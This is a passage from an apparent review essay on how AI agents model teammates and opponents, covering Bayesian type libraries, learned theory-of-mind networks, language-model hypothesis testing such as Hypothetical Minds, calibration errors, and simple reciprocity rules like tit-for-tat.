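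Elhadad and colleagues developed GRAIL, which trains a separate policy to imitate past behaviour for each possible goal, then picks the goal whose policy best matches a new path. They compared it with a method that learns the optimal behaviour for each goal, using a small grid with six possible goals and agents that made pointless turns. After seeing 30% of a path, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and the other method scored 0.57. After 10%, the scores were 0.42 and 0.31. Knowing an agent's habits helped in both cases, but neither method was reliable after only 10% of a path.

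### Collecting, matching and responding

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, turned the idea of a library into an algorithm called PLASTIC. The agent starts by collecting behaviours from past teammates or from experts. One version, PLASTIC-Model, stores a model of each past team's behaviour and uses these models to plan during play. PLASTIC-Policy instead stores a policy for cooperating with each past team and chooses among those policies, so it computes less during play.

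A type-based agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each action it sees, as in inverse planning, but it takes the likelihoods from stored behaviours instead of working out which actions would be sensible. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) treats each type as a black box, so a type can be a handwritten rule, a neural network or anything else that predicts actions. A type can also have adjustable parameters, such as how far an agent can see, which the observer estimates along with the type. Researchers commonly give all types the same prior probability, according to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022).

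The agent then has to choose its own action. Ideally, it picks the one with the highest expected value over all the types,

the sum, over all types, of P(type) × Q(action, type),

where Q(action, type) is the total payoff it can expect from that action if the teammate is of that type. Many methods take a shortcut. They store the best policy for each type and follow each policy with a probability equal to the type's posterior. The shortcut avoids planning, but it can never produce an action that isn't part of the best policy for at least one type. It therefore misses compromises that are second best for every type, and actions whose main use is to find out which type the teammate is.

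Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot soccer. Independent developers wrote these teammates without designing them to be similar, but past and present teammates were still similar enough for PLASTIC to adapt quickly. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone) describes the soccer task, in which the agent reuses policies it learned with earlier teammates. *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates* (Barrett, Stone and colleagues, 2013) introduced an algorithm for cases where the agent also has a few observations of its current teammates from before they start working together. The algorithm combines these observations with knowledge from other teams.

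These results are encouraging for an agent that meets strangers, but PLASTIC assumes that the agent already knows how the environment works. It also assumes that all teammates share the agent's goals, so the agent has to infer how they cooperate but not whether they want to.

### Four types of partner

In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) simulated a trust game. In each round, the observer has 10 units and can invest up to 5 of them with a partner. It gets back 1.5 times its investment if the partner cooperates and nothing if the partner defects. Each invested unit therefore gains 0.5 or loses 1, so investing is profitable on average if the chance of cooperation is above 1 / (0.5 + 1), or two thirds.

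Each partner has one of four types and a trusting, neutral or hostile stance towards the observer. The first three rows of the table give Shah and Pashea's figures for how likely a partner is to cooperate. The last three show what an observer should believe after three cooperative moves if it starts by considering the four types equally likely and knows the partner's stance, which stays the same.

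| | Cooperator | Reciprocator | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating when trusting | 95% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Chance of cooperating when neutral | 80% | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| Chance of cooperating when hostile | 55% | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Belief after three cooperative moves, trusting | 40% | 34% | 16% | 10% |
| Belief after three cooperative moves, neutral | 50% | 34% | 4% | 12% |
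| Belief after three cooperative moves, hostile | 70% | 11% | 0.4% | 18% |

For a trusting partner, the likelihoods of three cooperative moves are 0.95³, 0.90³, 0.70³ and 0.60³, or about 0.86, 0.73, 0.34 and 0.22. Dividing each by their sum gives 40%, 34%, 16% and 10%. Cooperation alone barely separates these types, because all of them usually cooperate with someone they trust. The cooperator would become twice as likely as the reciprocator only after 13 cooperative moves in a row. A single defection after the first three moves would be more informative, making the exploiter the most likely type, at 34%, and reducing the cooperator to 14%.

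The observer can still make a good decision without separating the types. After three cooperative moves, the chance that a trusting partner will cooperate again is 86%, averaged over the observer's beliefs. That is well above the break-even point of two thirds, so the observer should invest all 5 units. But if the same partner then became neutral, the chance would fall to 66%, just below break-even. Investing would be profitable with a reciprocator but not with an exploiter, so the observer would need to know which type it faced.

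Shah and Pashea's agent doesn't know its partners' stances either, so it infers stance and type together. It keeps separate beliefs about each of its four partners, since one partner's defection is no evidence about another. It also allows for a 5% chance that a partner changes type between rounds. If it didn't, an observer that had become certain a partner was a cooperator would stay certain whatever the partner did. With the 5% chance included, two defections in a row by a trusting partner would lower the probability that the partner is a cooperator from 100% to 32%, and a third would lower it to 6%. The drawback is that, even in ordinary rounds, the observer can never be more than 95% sure of a partner's type before the next move.

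Recognising types did not make the agent very selective. When it could choose its partner over 200 rounds, it chose the cooperator about 30% of the time and the exploiter 24%. This may be partly because large investments make partners more trusting, and even a trusting exploiter cooperates just often enough to make investing worthwhile.

### Learning the types from a population

In the trust game, researchers wrote down the four types and their probabilities. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn such knowledge by observing many agents. Over a long training period, the network's weights come to reflect what agents in the population have in common. When the network observes a new agent, the weights stay fixed and it quickly builds a short numerical description of that individual. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare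 the weights to a prior and the description to a posterior.

ToMnet has three parts. A character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds these lists together. A mental state net similarly processes what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction net combines both results with the current situation to predict what the agent will do next. During training, the network receives some of an agent's behaviour, predicts more of it and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, then repeats this with another agent.

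The simplest experiment shows what the network gains from knowing the population. Agents on a grid chose at random among five actions, and each agent had its own fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent strongly preferred a single action. In another, most agents mixed their actions. Suppose an observer sees a new agent move left once. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the agent will move left next time as

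(1 + α) / (1 + 5α),

where α is small for populations with strong preferences. At α = 0.01, the chance is 96%. At α = 3, it is only 25%, little more than the 20% an observer would assume before seeing anything. One action can thus reveal a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the population.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate network on 1,000 agents from each population. The networks' predictions closely matched the Bayesian calculation, although nobody had programmed them to perform it. A network trained on one population predicted another less well because its prior was wrong for that population. After training on a mixture of populations, a network could infer both the kind of population an agent came from and what the agent itself was like. In later experiments, ToMnet inferred the goals of agents that planned, and its predictions allowed for agents having false beliefs.

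The network learns quickly about an individual only because it was trained on many others, and *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists this need for training data among the method's limitations. Rabinowitz and colleagues' network also observed only agents that acted alone. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using one model to predict several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

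In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) trained a belief network together with a policy that acts on its beliefs. The network separates another agent's lasting character from its changing mental state and represents uncertainty about both. The policy takes the whole belief as input, so it can learn when finding out more about the other agent is worthwhile.

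They first tested it in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and −1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. The trained agent played 13 rounds against one of three versions of tit-for-tat, which swerved after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The network's estimate of the opponent's character distinguished the three versions after one or two moves. Its estimate of the opponent's mental state encoded how many times the agent had recently swerved.

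The best strategy in this game is to swerve until the opponent swerves too, which reveals its type. After that, the agent swerves just often enough to make the opponent swerve again, and drives straight when it does. This earns 8 points every two, three or four rounds, whereas mutual swerving earns 1 point per round. The agent learned to identify its opponent in order to take advantage of it. Good inference about others doesn't make an agent cooperative, because the agent uses what it learns to increase whatever payoff its designers gave it.

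Zintgraf and colleagues also tested a cooperative game in which two agents collected coloured coins and took them to matching banks. The partner collected one colour, the other, or alternated between them. The agent with explicit beliefs scored 10.1, compared with 7.7 for an agent with memory but no separate model of its partner, and 1.3 for one that couldn't adapt. All the partners came from the small set the agent had trained with, so the result shows how well it could tell familiar types apart.

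### Using oneself as the model

An agent that has never met another can still use itself as an example of a decision-maker. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents infer the other player's goal by working out what goal would have led them to act as that player did.

Each agent has a network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its guess about the other player's goal, and returns a probability for each action. To update its guess, the agent runs the same network with the two goals swapped, compares the predicted action with the one the other player took, and adjusts the guess to make the action taken more likely. In most of the experiments, it made ten such adjustments after each move. Each possible goal serves as a type, and the agent uses its own policy to calculate how likely the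 other player's actions are under each type.

Raileanu and colleagues tried this in three grid games. In the coin game, each player had a secret colour, and both earned points for coins of either player's colour but lost points for coins of a third colour. In the recipe game, the players competed for scarce ingredients. In the door game, one player had to stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal. Agents inferred the other player's goal correctly in about 60% to 80% of episodes, by a strict measure that required the guess to stay correct until the end of the game. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the successful inferences came within the first five steps. Agents needed longer in the door game.

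The coin game also provides evidence against the argument that an agent can match behaviours without inferring goals. Two rival methods learned to predict the other player's next action with about 50% accuracy but never explicitly guessed its goal. They collected as many coins of the harmful third colour as of the other player's colour, so predicting a partner's next action was not enough to learn how to help it. The agents that inferred goals collected significantly more of the useful coins.

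The method works only if the other player would act much as the agent would with the same goal. In the door game, agents could interpret each other only after learning both roles. Raileanu and colleagues left new partners, changing strategies and players unlike the agent to future work. *EMOTE*, by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, relaxes the assumption that both agents value the same things. If I love chocolate and you love liquorice, I can understand your behaviour by imagining the liquorice as chocolate. EMOTE learns these substitutions, but it still assumes that everything one agent values has a counterpart that the other values about as much. An agent with a much stronger desire than any of the observer's would break that assumption.

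### Identifying a team without seeing what it does

Most of these methods require the observer to see other agents' actions, which it often can't do. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) trained a model with full information about the other agents so that it could later infer their behaviour from the observer's own actions and limited view. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) removed the need for full information even during training.

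The RecBayes agent learns a policy for each combination of known team and known task by practising with that team on that task. It records only its own actions and its partial view of the surroundings, then trains a classifier on these records to recognise the combination. During play, the classifier updates the probability of each combination at every step, and the agent mixes its stored policies in proportion to these probabilities. The agent can recognise a team from changes in what it sees, without ever receiving a record of its teammates' moves.

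Ribeiro and colleagues tested two versions in foraging and hunting games with up to 970,200 states, where the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself. Teams used one of three strategies, and tasks differed in the direction from which each member had to approach a target. A random agent scored 0 and an original member of the team scored 1, and the researchers counted 0.90 or more as near-optimal. One version was near-optimal in 10 of 12 settings, and the other in 11.

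The scale makes some of these results look better than they are, because random play is so slow. In one foraging setting, teams took about 9 steps with an original teammate, 34 with RecBayes and 412 with a random agent. RecBayes scored 0.94, although its team took more than three times as long as it would have with the original teammate. In most settings where the task was fixed and only the team was unknown, RecBayes came much closer to the original teammate's speed, and in the hunting game it was faster. Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes only with teams and tasks it had practised with.

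### An agent outside the library

The main difficulty for this view is an agent that fits none of the known types. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types on the list, so some type always looks best even if none fits. Suppose an observer in the trust game has only the four types for a trusting partner and meets an agent that always defects. After ten defections, the observer is 95% sure that the partner is the random type, because that type defects most often, and so it expects cooperation on the next move with probability 61%. More defections will only make it surer of the wrong type. Shah and Pashea's agent would do better here, since it could conclude that the partner was hostile, but only because someone had included hostility in its model.

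Matching a teammate to the wrong type can be worse than matching it to none. Barrett and colleagues score an observer by comparing its predictions with the teammate's true action probabilities. Perfect predictions score 1, and treating all actions as equally likely scores 0. Predictions further from the truth than that score below 0, and the lowest possible score is −1. An observer that is sure its partner is a trusting cooperator, when the partner is really a hostile exploiter, scores −0.66, which is worse than if it had treated all actions as equally likely.

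The observer can notice such failures by checking whether its beliefs predict what happens. Shah and Pashea's agent does this for each partner. Its confidence rises when it had given the partner's response a probability above 50%, and falls when it had given a lower one. The agent uses this confidence to decide how firmly to commit to a plan. In the example of the constant defector, the observer gives each new defection a probability of about 39%, so under this rule its confidence would keep falling even as it assigned most of the probability to one type.

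However, the check reacts slowly when a partner changes. In one test, an exploiter that had been trusting became hostile at round 31, and the agent's earlier confidence continued to affect its choices. The agent still earned about 58 points more over 120 rounds than one without the confidence measure.

Another reply is to make the library less rigid. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) points out that many methods prepare responses only to types specified by hand. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) represents types as points in a continuous space, so a new teammate can fall between those the agent has met. The agent learns this space without being told anyone's true type, and can handle teammates who join or leave. However, the agent generalises well to unseen teammates only if it has already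 met similar behaviour.

Sun, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Collaboration with Dynamic Open Ad Hoc Team via Team State Modelling*, let the number of types grow. They group teammates' policies with a model called the Chinese restaurant process. Before the observer has seen a new agent act, the chance that the agent belongs to an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and there is always some chance that it starts a new group. The observer then updates these chances according to how well each group explains what the agent does. The full method, which also models relationships within the team, outperformed earlier methods in four benchmark games.

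In the trust game, suppose the observer reserves a 10% chance for a new type and, knowing nothing about that type, treats every rate of cooperation as equally likely. After three defections by a trusting partner, the probability of a new type rises to 55%. After ten, it exceeds 99%, and the observer puts the chance of cooperation on the next move at only about 8%, which corrects the error in the earlier example.

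But if the partner cooperates three times, the probability of a new type falls from 10% to 5%, because the known types predict cooperation well. A new kind of agent that cooperates at first, perhaps because it is an impostor, will look like a familiar one. The open list helps when strangers do something unusual, but an observer with few interactions may not see this in time.

### Teammates with goals of their own

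Another weakness is the assumption that teammates share the agent's goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies an agent that has to decide whether to cooperate at all with a teammate who may share all, some or none of its goals. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and either rewards a teammate too or can be achieved alone.

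In one of their games, two agents on a grid can each earn 1 by meeting at a corner they both value, or an agent can go to the centre alone and earn 0.2. Going to the corner is worthwhile if the other agent is more than 20% likely to come. When the agents shared no goals, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chose the correct square less than 30% of the time, because it kept going to corners where the other would not join it.

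Taylor-Davies and colleagues' own method, GRILL, imitates other agents to learn how to reach each goal, and separately uses trial and error to learn which goal to pursue. In a harder game with three kinds of fruit, it chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time and earned more reward than competing methods, whether the agents shared all, some or none of their goals. But it still worked alone too often when cooperation would have earned more reward.

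They also tested how much it helps to model the teammate by predicting its actions. Agents in these games display a noisy signal of their goals. When the signal was fairly clear, adding a model of the teammate raised the average score in the fruit game by only 5.5%. When the signal was very noisy, the gain was 95%, and with no signal it was 143%. Inferring goals from behaviour was most useful when the agent had no easier way to learn them. The experiments had only one teammate at a time, and its possible goals came from a short list built into the game.

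## The view that language models can supply the hypotheses

Every library in the last section held only types that researchers had written down or an agent had already met. Researchers who build agents on language models, including Logan Cross, Violet Xiang and Nick Haber, want to remove that restriction by having a language model propose explanations during the interaction.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a list of hypotheses is hard to write in advance. Suppose an opponent's next move depends only on what both players did in the last round. A round can end in nine ways and the opponent has three possible replies to each, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 rules. After an observer had seen the reply to five of the nine outcomes, 81 rules would still fit. A person would ignore nearly all of them and first try something like "always plays rock" or "plays whatever would have beaten my last move". A language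 model can do the same, because its training text contains much about how people and programs behave in games. Its suggestions may still be wrong, so the observer also needs a way to test them.

### Hypothetical Minds

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, combined the proposing and the testing in a single agent. After each interaction, the agent goes through five steps:

1. It asks a language model to explain the other agent's strategy in words, given a record of what has happened so far.
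2. It asks the model what the other agent will do next if that explanation is true, and repeats the question for the best earlier explanations.
3. It sees what the other agent does, and raises the score of each explanation that predicted it and lowers the rest.
4. It shows the model the highest-scoring explanations when asking for a new one, so that the model can refine them.
5. It asks the model for a plan that would work well against the best explanation.

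The scoring rule comes from the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed to describe how animals learn associations:

new score = old score + α × (r − old score),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Cross and colleagues set α to 0.3 and treat an explanation as validated once its score reaches 0.7. The agent then plans with that explanation and stops looking for others until the score falls below 0.7 again. If no explanation has reached the threshold, it uses the newest one.

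Suppose the opponent always plays the move that beats the observer's previous one, and the observer is testing two explanations that both start at 0.

| Round | Observer's previous move | Opponent plays | Score of "always plays paper" | Score of "beats my previous move" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rock | Paper | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Rock | Paper | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | Paper | Scissors | 0.06 | 0.66 |
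| 5 | Scissors | Rock | −0.26 | 0.76 |

The two explanations stay tied as long as the observer keeps playing rock, just as Grim and an unconditional cooperator look alike to someone who always cooperates. The correct explanation needs four successful predictions in a row to reach the threshold, and a single failure always drops it back below, because even a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.4.

The rule also gives more weight to recent predictions. Three hits followed by a miss give a score of 0.16, while a miss followed by three hits gives 0.55. Bayes' rule with fixed types would treat the two records alike. Favouring recent evidence helps against opponents that change strategy partway through, as several did in the tests.

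### Results in Melting Pot

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four environments from Melting Pot, a collection of games for measuring how well agents cope with others they haven't trained with. The tests covered 30 scenarios, each with a different set of partners or opponents. In two of the environments, players walk around a map collecting resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors, then challenge each other. One has two players and the other has eight, and the agent keeps separate explanations for each opponent. In the third, two cooks in a divided kitchen make soup. The fourth is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same collecting and challenging. The prompts included the rules of each game but no information about the other players' strategies.

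Three of the comparison agents used a language model but did not test explanations this way, and two were trained by reinforcement learning, sometimes for a billion steps or more. The table gives average rewards per episode for some scenarios.

| Scenario | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | Best reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, opponent always plays rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
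| Two players, opponent beats the agent's last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | 0.5 |
| Eight players, all opponents play scissors | 32.1 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Cooking with a skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 244.0 |
| Cooking with an unhelpful partner | 426.8 | 398.1 | 62.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 102.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner always defects | 21.9 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
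| Prisoner's dilemma, partner plays tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |

Hypothetical Minds scored highest in all nine two-player rock-paper-scissors scenarios, six of the eight scenarios with eight players, and all three cooking scenarios. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a reinforcement-learning agent called OPRE scored highest in eight of the ten scenarios and averaged 48.8, compared with 40.8 for Hypothetical Minds. Cross and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed habit can do well in this game without identifying its partner, and that OPRE probably collected resources more efficiently. Hypothetical Minds often crossed the map for resources it could have picked up nearby. It did best with partners that responded to its behaviour. Against two that began by defecting, it defected until they switched to conditional cooperation, then cooperated.

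In the two-player rock-paper-scissors game, the agent's rewards were near zero or negative until it validated an explanation and high afterwards, so most of the benefit comes after the first few encounters. An observer that meets a stranger only three times could not validate any explanation under this rule and would have to act on its latest guess.

The opponents also used strategies that people have written about at length, such as tit-for-tat, always defecting and always playing rock, so a language model is likely to suggest these early. The tests show that a model can identify a familiar strategy that nobody listed for it, but they give less evidence about whether it can identify a strategy unlike anything in its training text.

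### Which parts of the method matter

Cross and colleagues removed parts of the agent and tested the rest in the two-player rock-paper-scissors game. The weakest version asked GPT-4 to do all the reasoning about the opponent in one step. Asking for the explanation and the plan separately helped, but the model still found the right explanation only sometimes. Adding the scores raised performance again, and both versions that combined separate prompts with scoring averaged more than 10 in every scenario. Refinement helped most against the opponent that plays whatever beats the agent's last move, a strategy that is hard to guess outright.

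The largest improvement came from keeping some earlier explanations instead of none. An agent that relies only on its newest explanation can find the right one in one round and replace it in the next. Keeping more than three brought little further benefit, and keeping more than five may have worsened the results.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, so scoring explanations could not make up for a model that rarely proposed good ones. An episode of 1,000 steps with GPT-4 cost about $10.

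### From a belief to a change of behaviour

*Hypothetical Minds* relied on the language model to turn an explanation of another agent's behaviour into a plan. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, argue that this step can fail even when the explanation is good. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Their version of Hypothetical Minds recognised what a tit-for-tat opponent would do next, but chose the best reply for that round alone and became stuck in mutual defection. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 10 + 9 × 2 = 28, while always cooperating earns 60.

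Their agent, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, adds a review after each round. It calculates its regret, which is how much more it could have earned with a different action, then rates each possible strategy by

(1 − w) × expected payoff − w × regret,

where w sets how much the review counts. It keeps its current strategy while the results are good and otherwise tries another or asks the model for a new one. In an example match with tit-for-tat, this agent returned to stable cooperation.

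The model's recovery from the loop probably came from its reasoning about the longer history, because the formula alone can't explain it. Liu and colleagues calculate regret with the opponent's action held fixed, so defecting is always the best reply. Cooperating has a regret of 4 if the opponent cooperates and 2 if it defects, and defecting has none.

Reflective Hypothetical Mind scored highest against three of six prisoner's dilemma opponents, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored highest against the other three. The reflective agent had a clearer advantage in coordination games, rock-paper-scissors, and a game of dividing troops among battlefields, though each result is an average of only five runs. Liu and colleagues also prove that their method eventually finds the best response if the opponent's strategy is fixed and the hypotheses include the true explanation, which the language model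 is supposed to supply.

### Matching a partner's depth of reasoning

Agents can also fail to coordinate because they think about each other in the same way. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side.

They distinguish three depths of reasoning. A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment, a level-1 agent assumes that its partner is level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes that its partner is level 1. In one of their games, two agents choose between two options for 15 rounds, and each earns 5 points whenever their choices differ. The agents begin with the same choice. A level-0 agent then switches. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays, and a level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches.

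When agents remembered only the previous round, pairs one level apart scored the full 75 points and all other pairs scored 0. Two level-1 agents, for example, each waited for the other to move. In Overcooked, a cooking game, pairs one level apart finished in 44 to 51 steps on average, and other pairs took between 84 and the limit of 100.

The adaptive agent has a language model predict what a partner at each of the three levels would do next. It then responds to the prediction of whichever level has been predicting well. One version multiplies a level's weight by about 0.37 after each wrong prediction. If two levels are wrong three times in a row while the other is right, the other's weight rises from 33% to 91%. In the two-option game, the agent can't distinguish level 0 from level 2, since both switch after a clash, but the same response works for both.

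Adaptive agents scored between 70 and 75 points with partners of a fixed level. When two adaptive agents were paired and each followed whichever level had the fewest errors, they scored 0 because they switched levels at the same moment and in the same direction. Choosing a level at random in proportion to its weight broke this symmetry and raised the score to 68.

Depth matters less when more combinations of actions work. With three options and a setting that made the language model choose more randomly, matched pairs averaged 47 to 74 points and mismatched pairs 41 to 66. Estimating a partner's depth is therefore most useful when there are few ways to coordinate and the partner acts predictably.

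### What the model replaces in Bayes' rule

In other systems, the researchers supply the hypotheses and the language model rates how well each one fits the evidence. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot built a structure from nine pieces. Each knew only how the finished structure should look from their own side. The robot began by giving each of four possible views for the person a probability of 25%. For each view, a language model predicted what a person with that goal would do, then rated how well the predictions matched what the person had done. These ratings replaced the noisy-rational likelihood of inverse planning, which would have required solving a planning problem for every goal.

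Five people each worked with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average when the robot inferred their goal and 6.4 when it used the same language model without this inference. The average probability assigned to the correct view rose after each of the two updates in a task. Four of the five people gave up in frustration when reinforcement learning controlled the robot, although two such controllers had completed all ten of their simulated tasks together. The language-model planner also had trouble with an unfamiliar kind of partner, failing all ten times when paired with the reinforcement-learning controller in simulation.

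*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) removes the language model from the inference. Its BayesBeliefAgent has a fixed list of skills, such as chopping or washing, and uses its own controller to work out how likely a partner's movements would be under each. The language model only chooses the agent's next skill. With unfamiliar partners, the version using GPT-4o outscored Hypothetical Minds in eight of nine cooking settings, though reinforcement-learning agents beat both in most. Much of BayesBeliefAgent's advantage seems to come from when it changes its plan, so better inference may not explain the higher scores.

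The table shows how the systems divide the work.

| System | Source of the hypotheses | In place of the prior | In place of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds and its reflective successor | Language model, in words | The model's background knowledge and the best earlier explanations | Running score of the model's right and wrong predictions |
| Adaptive theory of mind | Researchers, three levels | Equal weights | Right and wrong predictions that the model makes at each level |
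| Building robot | Researchers, four views | Equal probabilities | The model's rating of how well the actions fit each view |
| BayesBeliefAgent | Researchers, a list of skills | Counts of the skills the partner has used | The agent's own controller, with no language model |

A language model can do more than propose hypotheses. In *AutoToM* (2025), it also estimates the likelihoods. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses the model in place of the whole of Bayes' rule. The model receives the game's rules and history, and the paper treats the model's probabilities for the opponent's next move as the prediction a Bayesian would make after updating.

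A language model can also do a smaller part of the inference. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write many short programs that would produce the observed behaviour, and gives shorter programs a higher prior. This preference has a mathematical basis. For an ideal observer that considers every program, the total expected prediction error has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Such an observer therefore learns to predict simple agents quickly, but a language model writes only a sample of the possible programs.

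### When the model's probabilities are wrong

A poor prior does limited damage if the observer keeps testing and asking for new hypotheses. Errors in the likelihood are more serious because they compound as the observer multiplies likelihoods across observations. A model is well calibrated if events it assigns 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. With a poorly calibrated model, the observer can have the right hypotheses and evidence and still be much too confident or not confident enough.

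In the earlier three-option example, a cooperative agent was eight times as likely to pick A as a neutral or competitive one. Suppose a language model has to estimate that ratio. The table shows how confident the observer becomes that the agent is cooperative.

| Model's ratio for each A | After one A | After two As |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8, too weak | 59% | 80% |
| 8, correct | 80% | 97% |
| 64, too strong | 97% | 99.95% |

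With the weak ratio, the observer needs twice as many interactions to reach the same confidence, and at the 75% threshold from that example, it wrongly turns this agent away after one A. The strong ratio is more dangerous. When the possible loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, and the observer accepts after one A even though the true probability is only 80%. Its average result is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, a loss as large as the gain from a good partner.

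Models can make both kinds of error. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave every candidate goal the same likelihood after one block was placed on another, on the grounds that this was too little evidence. Equal likelihoods leave the observer's beliefs unchanged. *AutoToM* can produce inaccurate likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, as they often are after only a few interactions.

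Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared three open-weight models' answers about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, with beliefs recovered from the models' internal activity by a simple statistical readout. The readout was more accurate in four of five tests, so a model's answers can leave out information that is present in its internal activity. In repeated games, the recovered beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. The models were fairly small, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better.

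If a model gives zero probability to a cooperative agent refusing a request, one refusal permanently rules out the hypothesis that the agent is cooperative, however much the agent helps afterwards. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents* therefore assumes that the model never gives zero probability to something that can happen. A designer can enforce this by setting a small minimum for every likelihood.

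*Hypothetical Minds* asks for a predicted move and checks it, instead of asking for probabilities. This makes the method less sensitive to calibration, but it scores explanations that involve chance too low. An explanation that is right a fraction p of the time averages 2p − 1 in the long run, so it must be right 85% of the time to average 0.7, the threshold. If a partner cooperates at random 70% of the time, the best possible explanation averages 0.4 and passes the threshold only during lucky runs.

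Describing a partner in words may encourage overconfidence. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue that a written description tends to settle on one account of the partner when several are still possible. They trained a model to represent its partner's likely reasoning as ten lists of numbers, which can keep several possibilities open, and to use these before deciding what to do. In Overcooked, the model's average score was 94.7 before training, 98.9 with adaptive theory of mind, 97.6 after training to describe its partner's reasoning in words, and 106.7 with the numerical version. It scored 117.7 when given the partner's actual thoughts. The numerical version needs access to a partner's reasoning during training, and people can't check its representation of the partner by reading it.

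## The view that an agent can act well without knowing the others' goals

Every approach described so far depends on judging the other agent, and a wrong judgment can lead to a bad outcome. Game theorists such as Robert Axelrod and Anatol Rapoport, and later researchers who study learning in games, looked instead for rules of behaviour that work acceptably whoever the other agent is. They judged each rule by the payoff it secures.

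Tit-for-tat can do well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing what its opponent wants. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. An agent that always defects gets at least n points over n rounds, but it loses any chance of lasting cooperation. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. It gets at least n − 1 points against any opponent, because after a round in which it gets 0, it defects until the opponent cooperates, which gives it 5. With another tit-for-tat player, it gets 3n.

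### Three simple rules

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines several well-known rules by how likely an agent is to cooperate after each possible result of the previous round. An agent following any of the three rules below cooperates in the first round.

| Result of the last round | Agent's payoff | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
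|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the other defected | 0 | 0% | q | 0% |
| Only the agent defected | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both defected | 1 | 0% | q | 100% |

Generous tit-for-tat copies the other agent's last action, except that it cooperates after a defection with probability q. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last action if that earned a payoff of 5 or 3, and otherwise switches.

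The rules differ most after a mistake. Suppose two agents following the same rule cooperate until the second defects by accident. In the next table, C means cooperate and D means defect, and the first agent's move is listed first.

| Rule both agents follow | Mistake | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later | 4 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
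| Generous tit-for-tat, if the second agent forgives | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |

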